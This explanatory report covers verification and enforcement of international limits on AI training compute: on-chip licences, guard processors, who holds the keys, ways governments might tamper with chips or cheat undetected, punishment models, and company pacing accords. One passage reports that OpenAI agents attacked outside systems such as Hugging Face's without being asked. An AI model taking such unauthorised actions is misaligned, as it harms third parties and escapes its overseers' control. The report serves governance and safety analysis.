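A slow reply proves little, because busy networks also cause delays. A chip that its owner never connects to the internet sends no reply. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the method would need only several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

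Once the chip is working, a meter could count its operations. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic and for traffic with other chips, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them. Even with a perfect meter, inspectors would need to know which chips had worked together, because a run of 10²⁶ operations on 30,000 chips takes about 3.3 × 10²¹ operations per chip, as many as each would do in 96 days of permitted work.

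Limits on the links between chips could help enforce an agreement. One version would keep traffic between groups of chips below one gigabyte a second. If a whole group shared a link of that speed, sending a model's 10 billion weights, at two bytes each, would take 20 seconds. This would severely slow training that synchronises every few seconds.

But developers have found ways to synchronise less often. A start-up trained INTELLECT-1, a model of about that size, across several continents and synchronised it once every 38 minutes. A 20-second wait each time would have added less than 1% to the training time. For a model with a trillion weights, the wait would be 33 minutes, so the limit would still hinder very large models until developers learned to send less data.

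The last control is a licence that the owner must keep renewing. Each licence is a signed file that lets one particular chip run for a set time or number of operations. It includes a random number that the chip has just generated, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence or borrow another chip's. The owner can deliver the file by hand, so the control also works for chips that are never online. In a RAND scheme, a chip whose licence has expired drops to 1% of its normal speed. At that speed, 30,000 H100s would need about 26 years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

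A licence would be safer if it expired after a set number of operations rather than a set number of days. A 30-day licence is too short for 30,000 H100s to finish the forbidden run, but 100,000 could finish it in that time.

### A guard beside the chip

Engineers disagree about where to put these controls. James Petrie, a researcher on AI hardware, proposed scattering thousands of tiny circuits across the chip. Each would check the licence and control a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. With fewer than 40,000 transistors in each circuit, 10,000 circuits would take up about half a percent of an H100. A cheat would have to defeat many circuits, but none would have a protective casing.

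Petrie and several colleagues later proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, which concentrate the controls in one place. A "guarantee processor" sits beside the AI chip in a tamper-protected enclosure and monitors every instruction and all data going in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the system wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

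Because the rules are software, the parties could change them over time. They could start with a rule that only records how many operations go into each model, and later add one that stops an undeclared run at 10²⁶ operations. The guard would also keep hashes of the training data and avoid counting the same operations twice. By accounting for everything the chip did, it could show that the chip did nothing else, which rerunning samples of a declared training run cannot show.

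Nobody has built a complete FlexHEG system. Passing all of a chip's traffic through a guard could slow the chip down, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that published work has not yet addressed how much. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. They also think governments would probably reject fully automatic compliance checks as a violation of their sovereignty.

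### Who holds the keys?

A party that can sign licences can stop the chips, and if it can sign new rules, it can also change the agreement. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from either all or a majority of an agreed group of governments. The choice between unanimity and a majority matters a great deal when there are only two main parties.

| Signatures needed to renew a licence | What Washington or Beijing could do alone |
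|---|---|
| Either government's | License its own chips, so that the limit no longer binds it |
| Both governments' | Stop the other's chips by refusing to sign |
| Any two of three, including a neutral country's | Nothing, unless the neutral country agrees |
| Any three of five governments' | Nothing, unless two others agree |

The default matters for licences, as it does for challenge inspections. If licences renewed automatically until both governments agreed to stop them, a violator could block its own punishment. If either government could stop them alone, either one could threaten the other's hospitals and banks in an unrelated trade dispute.

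The satellite blackout that Washington requested during the Iran war showed that this danger is realistic. A government that controlled chip licences could put much more pressure on other countries, and could also use the licences against companies or critics at home. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Sharing control among several governments also protects against theft. If each of five governments independently had a 5% chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance of at least three keys being stolen would be about 0.1%. But requiring more signatures makes the system easier to paralyse. Nobody has settled what the chips should do if a government stops responding because of a war or a coup. Long licences would give the parties time to resolve this, but would also give a cheat more time to finish a forbidden run.

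The parties would also have to choose their signature method carefully. Some designs fix the public keys permanently in the chip. If AI or a quantum computer later broke the method, anyone who could forge a licence could run the chips without limit, and the parties might have to replace the hardware.

### What exists and what is still research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers. Some appear in more than one tier because a simple version is easier to build than a secure one.

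| Tier | State of the technology | Monitoring and verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud companies' records, power meters, site inspections | Export controls, closing cloud accounts |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks in software, chip registries, attestation built on commercial features | Limits on the size of clusters, set outside the chip |
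| Needs research | Plausible, but without working prototypes | Secure on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG records | Off-switches, licences checked by hardware |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Several governments' cryptographic approval for each training run | Link limits built into chips |

The ratings come from one author's reading of published work, so a secret programme could be further ahead. By these ratings, governments can already regulate companies that keep honest records, but most of the hardware they would need to hold an unwilling rival to an agreement does not exist.

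The paper cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If serious work began in 2027, they would be common between about 2032 and 2035. In the paper's pessimistic scenario, the opportunity closes around 2032, as chip production spreads to more countries and developers learn to train across scattered computers. AI could speed up the design of the hardware, but it could also speed up those changes.

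### Washington starts with location

American lawmakers have started with chips that report their location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass that bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

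The Chip Security Act requires less than its name suggests. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips, and periodic visits to the buyer's site count as one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that these visits need not be random or at short notice. ZDNet Korea reports that the committee's version did not require location tracking or a remote off-switch, and that the department could waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

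The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put it in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

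A September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, found that signals from the chip would be the cheapest way to comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before going online.

Nvidia has begun to require some tracking itself. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, would have to use the Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for American audits. The software covers over 100,000 processors, or about 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Nvidia has not said what will happen to customers who do not comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs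 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

Fleet Intelligence also depends on a program that runs on the customer's own computers, and a smuggler could choose not to install it. Bloomberg recently found Nvidia hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia (*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*). Tracking could have exposed that diversion if somebody had expected reports from Malaysia and investigated when none came.

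Chinese officials object to American control over chips in China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* notes that Nvidia has denied that its products contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware. TechSpot reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service cannot disable a chip or change how it behaves.

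Even if Beijing accepted that assurance, it would learn nothing from the Act about chips in American data centres, because the Act covers only chips that leave the United States. An agreement between the two countries would need the same controls on both sides, including on the chips that China makes for itself.

### Could a government break the controls?

A government that owns a chip can spend months in a laboratory trying to break its security. Researchers have repeatedly published weaknesses in the secure hardware of several major manufacturers, so any design may eventually be broken.

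An attack on a chip matters more if it works on many chips at once. If a laboratory needs a day to alter one chip without damaging it, ten laboratories would need more than eight years to alter 30,000. To keep attacks this slow, each chip needs its own secret key, so that stealing one key does not unlock the other chips.

Tampering with the design before manufacture is a more serious threat, because every chip would have the same weakness. Buyers also fear this when a rival supplies the hardware. Petrie and colleagues recommend building the guard from open designs that anyone can study, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. Inspectors could then compare randomly chosen finished chips with the design, though this would destroy the chips. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the unsolved research problems.

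AI can make that search easier for both sides. As the Caliptra update flaw showed, AI can find serious mistakes in an open design that experts have already reviewed. This is useful before manufacture, when engineers can still correct the design. Afterwards, they can often patch firmware, but they cannot rewire millions of finished chips. For mistakes in the circuits, the share of discovered flaws that defenders fix in time (f in the model of software flaws) would therefore be close to zero. An AI model released two years after the chips could help a cheat far more than it would help the inspectors.

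The parties could reduce this risk by keeping the guard simple and proving mathematically that its licence check works before they manufacture it. Petrie's circuits are small enough to make such a proof plausible. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for protection against physical attacks, and a proof that the logic is correct does not show that the guard can withstand them.

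None of this helps with chips already in use. If the 20.2 million leading AI chips matched the H100 on average, they could perform more than 600 runs of 10²⁶ operations at the same time. If the world's stock doubled every year and every new chip had a guard, the old chips would make up only about 6% of the total after four years. But there could still be millions of them, and better training methods would have made each one more useful for cheating.

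Baker and colleagues think insecure chips may need replacing, although external devices that monitor network traffic could work with some of them. Koopmanschap and Barten's proposed fallback of switching off doubtful sites would also work for old chips. Until the old chips wear out, an agreement would therefore need people at the data centres as well as controls in the new chips.

### Seals instead of locks

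A control that a government can eventually defeat is still useful if defeating it leaves evidence, as breaking an IAEA seal does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* recommends the same standard for chips, so that inspectors can later find out whether an owner has tampered with the hardware.

Tampering is easier to detect because a large training run needs many chips. A cheat with 100,000 H100s would have to tamper with 30,000 of them to finish 10²⁶ operations in 96 days. If tampering always left a visible mark, an inspector who examined ten enclosures at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that had been tampered with. A cheat who tampered with only 1,000 chips would probably escape a check this small, but the run would take eight years.

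That advantage would shrink as training methods improved. After four years of threefold yearly gains, the same 1,000 chips would need only 36 days. Inspectors would then have to examine about 300 enclosures for a 95% chance of finding one that the cheat had opened. That number is still manageable, and inspecting the outside of an enclosure reveals nothing about the model inside. The owner might claim that the missing chips had failed and been scrapped, so the agreement should require owners to keep broken chips until inspectors have seen them.

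Seals do not stop the chips from working, however. If visits were three months apart, a cheat who broke 30,000 seals the day after one could finish more than 90% of the forbidden run before the inspectors returned. Monthly visits would cut that to about a third.

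## Can a violation be punished in time?

An inspector who finds 30,000 broken seals has proof of a violation, but the forbidden training run continues until a government acts. In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked, "After detection—what?" *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts his argument that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that "thinks it can discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

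*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) sorts the possible reactions to a violation. World opinion may turn against the violator. The injured state may respond politically, and it may also take military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement, or go further.

Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Restoration also seemed weak to him, because a cheat who faces nothing worse gains if the violation succeeds and otherwise returns to the old rivalry. He summarized the cheat's position as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the arms-limit model, restoration is the payoff P, so it deters only a state that valued the agreement. Iklé wanted responses that would leave the violator worse off than if the treaty had never existed, such as a large military build-up. But the injured state would have to pay for the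 build-up and risk a faster arms race, so a cheat might bet that it wouldn't respond this way.

### How long can punishment wait?

The basic model assumes that punishment begins the year after discovery. Suppose instead that discovery is certain but the cheat collects T for k years before anyone responds, and gets P in every later year. An honest state gets R throughout. Restraint then pays if

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

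In the starting case (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9), the right-hand side is 0.5. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, punishment can take at most six years. If T rises to 12, the right-hand side rises to 0.82 and punishment can take at most one year.

When punishment is slow, an agreement also needs a higher chance of detecting violations. The next table assumes that one side cheats until it is discovered, and that the other keeps complying while it decides what to do.

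| Extra years between discovery and punishment | Yearly chance of detection needed, T = 5 | Needed if T = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 50% |
| 1 | 14% | No chance is high enough |
| 2 | 18% | No chance is high enough |
| 4 | 36% | No chance is high enough |
| 5 | 61% | No chance is high enough |
| 6 | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

Real disputes can last for years, as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar did from 1983 to 1989. That radar was of little military use, but a state could gain much more from six years of a secret AI programme.

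Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate for the evaluator METR that AI models' "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If one state stopped at an agreed limit and another secretly kept to that trend, the second state's models could handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the first's after three months and ten times as long after a year.

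A violation that becomes more valuable every year leaves less time to respond. If the cheat's extra gain in the starting case begins at 2 and doubles each year, punishment must come within three years instead of six. If the gain grows tenfold each year, punishment must come within one year.

Tenfold growth is an extreme assumption, because a model that can do tasks ten times as long does not make an army ten times as strong. A cheat using a few hidden chips would probably also progress more slowly than the open industry. The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

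It is more doubtful whether these tasks represent real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers, and that forecasts based on them increasingly diverge from companies' own records. But those records also show rapid improvement. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October.

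### When a rival is about to become stronger

An agreement can also fail before anyone has cheated and there is anything to punish, because a state cannot bind itself to keep the agreement once it is much stronger. In 1995 James Fearon described this commitment problem as one reason rational states might fight a war that leaves both worse off. In 2006 Robert Powell showed that several apparently different causes of war share the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

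Suppose two states are dividing something worth 10 a year, or 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. State A is stronger and has a 70% chance of winning a war. The winner would keep everything, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. Attacking now is therefore worth 60 to A.

Next year State B will be the one with a 70% chance of winning. From then on B can get 60 by fighting, so it will accept no less, which leaves A at most 40. The most B can offer today is all of this year's 10. Peace is then worth 10 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 to A, so A attacks. B would promise to take less than 60 later, but A could not hold it to that promise.

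If B takes longer to overtake A, A can collect the full 10 for more years, and peace becomes possible.

| Years until B is the stronger state | Value to A of the best peaceful deal | Value to A of attacking now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 60 |
| 2 | 51 | 60 |
| 3 | 56 | 60 |
| 4 | 61 | 60 |

The total shift in power is the same in every row, and only its speed differs. An agreement that stretched B's rise from two years to four would help, but better monitoring would not, since B has hidden nothing. A limit on AI training could therefore reduce the danger of war even if it did not change who eventually led. "Attacking" could mean sabotaging B's data centres or trying to cut off its chips, rather than invading.

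Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* considers whether advanced AI systems that bargain with one another could make their promises more believable. They might jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them, which would examine each system and judge whether it intended to keep its promises. But running the arbitrator might use more resources than the extra cooperation would gain, and even a much more capable system might not be able to interpret a large neural network. Leskelä also points out that being able to make believable promises would make threats more believable too.

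### Would an AI lead last?

The commitment problem is severe only if a state expects its rival's advantage to be large and lasting. War on the Rocks argues that two competitors might accept limited monitoring for the warning it provides, as long as neither can be sure that a temporary lead would become permanent. If a lead could become permanent, the leading state would have little reason to take part.

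A small lead in AI could become a large one if AI helps to build better AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck ahead.

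Still, there are reasons to expect a rival to catch up. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, far more than the measured increase in the pace of progress. Either they overestimated its help or much of their extra output did not lead to better models. OpenAI reports that people remain central to its research, and that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code for running finished models. Rivals can also copy methods, and the compute needed to match a given model falls every year.

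A faster pace can widen a gap without making it permanent. Suppose a follower is six months behind and gets the same 1.9-fold speed-up six months after the leader. The gap grows from half a year of progress at the old pace to almost a full year, but the follower still reaches each level six months after the leader. The lead becomes permanent only if something, such as a chip shortage, stops the follower from getting the speed-up, or if the leader uses its six months to cripple the follower.

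There is therefore better evidence that the gap is widening than that it is permanent. That may not reassure the government that is behind, because six months could be long enough for a rival to break into its military networks. That government also cannot see the leader's best models. Anthropic's fastest progress involved models it had not released, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

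### Four ways to punish a state

If inspectors discover that a state has begun a secret training run, the other party could abandon the limit too, impose sanctions, stop selling chips or sabotage the data centre.

| Response | How soon would it work? | Cost to the state that responds | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw from the limit | Months, because it has to train its own model | It loses the benefits of the agreement | The race resumes |
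| Sanctions | Months to years | Lost trade, and favours owed to allies | Usually low |
| Stop supplying chips | At once for new chips, slowly for the total | Lost sales, and a stronger foreign chip industry | Moderate, since the target may withhold goods too |
| Sabotage | Hours or days if prepared in advance | It reveals its methods and access | High |

Withdrawal is the easiest threat to believe because a state can do it alone. But a state that had kept to the limit would start behind. Its own training run would take 96 days on 30,000 H100s, and the violator would use that time too. The state could save time by keeping the code and data for such a run ready, although this might look like preparation to cheat.

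Sanctions are slower because they work best when many countries join. Roberts notes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states little in Iraq's, because neither group felt directly threatened. A secret AI programme might alarm more countries, but only if they believed the accusation. Roberts argues that American allies had come to distrust Washington's evidence after a series of disputed claims, including the one that led it to bomb a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. He adds that some may have found it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

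Sanctions can still influence a state that wants something from the countries imposing them. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said they played an important part in its decision to make a deal. Iklé expected them to deter cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also expected the injured state to lose interest in punishing a breach it could no longer undo, because its other business with the violator would seem more important.

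Cutting off a violator's chip imports would not stop a training run in progress, because the violator would still have the chips it had already installed. The damage would grow over time. If the rest of the world doubled its chips every year and the violator could add none, the violator's stock would halve each year relative to everyone else's. But the threat works only against a state that still depends on imports, and China's growing supply of its own chips leaves the United States with less to withhold. China can also retaliate, as it did during a tariff dispute in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.

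Only sabotage could plausibly stop a training run within days. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, because no major power would expect a bid for dominance to succeed if its rivals could disable its AI project by cyberattack or, if necessary, with missiles. They named this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

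Punishing violations by sabotage would require each side to know when a rival's AI project had become dangerous, and to be sure of disabling it without destroying much else. The Stuxnet worm appears to have broken about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. An AI developer can similarly restart training from a saved copy of the model. If the sabotaged data centre also served the armed forces, their commanders might mistake the attack for the start of a war. A state that expected sabotage would also have reason to scatter and hide its chips, which would make any later agreement harder to verify.

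None of the four responses is at once quick, cheap and safe. If governments settled in advance which breaches are serious and how to punish each one, as War on the Rocks proposes, they would spend less time arguing after discovering a breach. Each government would still have to decide whether to carry out the punishment.

### Companies that say they want to slow down

Agreements between companies are easier to enforce than agreements between states, because a government can punish a company without starting a war. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said publicly that the industry should slow down. Their difficulty in doing so shows how much enforcement depends on the government using its power to punish.

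In July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being asked to. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, cited the incident in an essay calling for slower AI progress. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the pace of development, and that governments then seek an agreement with China. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly supported him the same day.

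If they all meant it, they were in a prisoner's dilemma like that of the two states in the arms-limit model. Senior staff at several of the companies had described the problem in July as "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Executives might also support a slowdown in public because they expect it never to happen, and nobody can tell from their statements which of them would comply.

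The companies could try to enforce a slowdown themselves by threatening to speed up if anyone cheated, but carrying out the threat would restart the race they had called dangerous. A fine would punish the cheater while the others kept to the limit. In the starting case, where a company that slows down alone gets S = 0, suppose a regulator catches every violation and charges 3 for each. A company that races while the other complies now gets 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 it would get by complying. If both race, each gets −2, less than the 0 it would get by complying. Complying is therefore the better choice whatever the other company does, even if they play only once. If the regulator caught half of all violations, a fine of 6 would have the same effect.

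Damage to reputation is a weaker penalty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. This may work well for practices that recruits can see and that require little sacrifice, but it seems much less likely to persuade a company to give up months of progress. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also speeds up its rivals by racing to stay ahead of them.

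### An accord without penalties

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The one-page accord describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside evaluator and have independent board members oversee the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development.

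Trump called the AI safety accord "morally binding". Nothing in it legally compels the companies or changes their commercial incentives, according to *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a Homeland Security Newswire article by a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investments. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The accord mostly states what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do. A government lawyer would strike out both words, the article says, because nobody could ever show that a company had broken a commitment worded that way.

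The accord's text is slightly firmer than this suggests. A passage quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) says the companies "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it. But the outside evaluators report to each company's own board, so a rival might never learn of a failure. The accord sets no penalty even if the rival finds out. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

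Publishing the evaluators' findings would only partly help. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and say that the redactions had affected the supporting evidence, so competitors had to trust METR's judgement. Companies therefore face the same trade-off between transparency and security as armies.

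### When slowing down together may be illegal

A binding private agreement would face a different obstacle, because it could be challenged in court as illegal. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim that the executives' statements amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs object only to companies slowing down together, not to a company doing so by itself.

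Each company can lawfully slow down alone, though it would lose customers. It needs its rivals to slow down too, but may break the law by making sure that they do. The plaintiffs still have to show that public expressions of support amounted to an agreement, and the court has not decided whether they did. But companies that lose such a case can owe three times the damage they caused, so even a weak claim could discourage them from discussing a slowdown.

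Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule that barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. Shared safety tests are easier to defend than a joint decision to release weaker products, since competitors in many industries set technical standards together.

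Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin safety work. That is true of work each company does alone, but less clear for limits they set together. In September a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) asked the leading laboratories to immediately negotiate a common pacing framework with independent checks. The request would not by itself protect them from an antitrust suit.

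American law lets competitors lobby together, even for legislation that would reduce competition. In November Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader powers to pace development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. At METR's doubling rate for task length, a company that skipped the wait could have models that handle tasks 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as a compliant company's models could. That lead would be a strong incentive to cheat, so a company willing to wait has reason to want the law to cover everyone.

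Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can absorb the cost of audits more easily than a new competitor. But it concerns who should write the rules and whom they should cover, and it does not make voluntary promises easier to enforce. Congress already has another bill to consider, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which a Republican and a Democrat negotiated in the House. LawAI, a legal research group, describes it as a comprehensive safety bill for the most advanced AI.

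American legislation would not bind a developer in China. President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Amodei himself opposes a complete pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep American restrictions on chip exports while the two governments negotiate. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.
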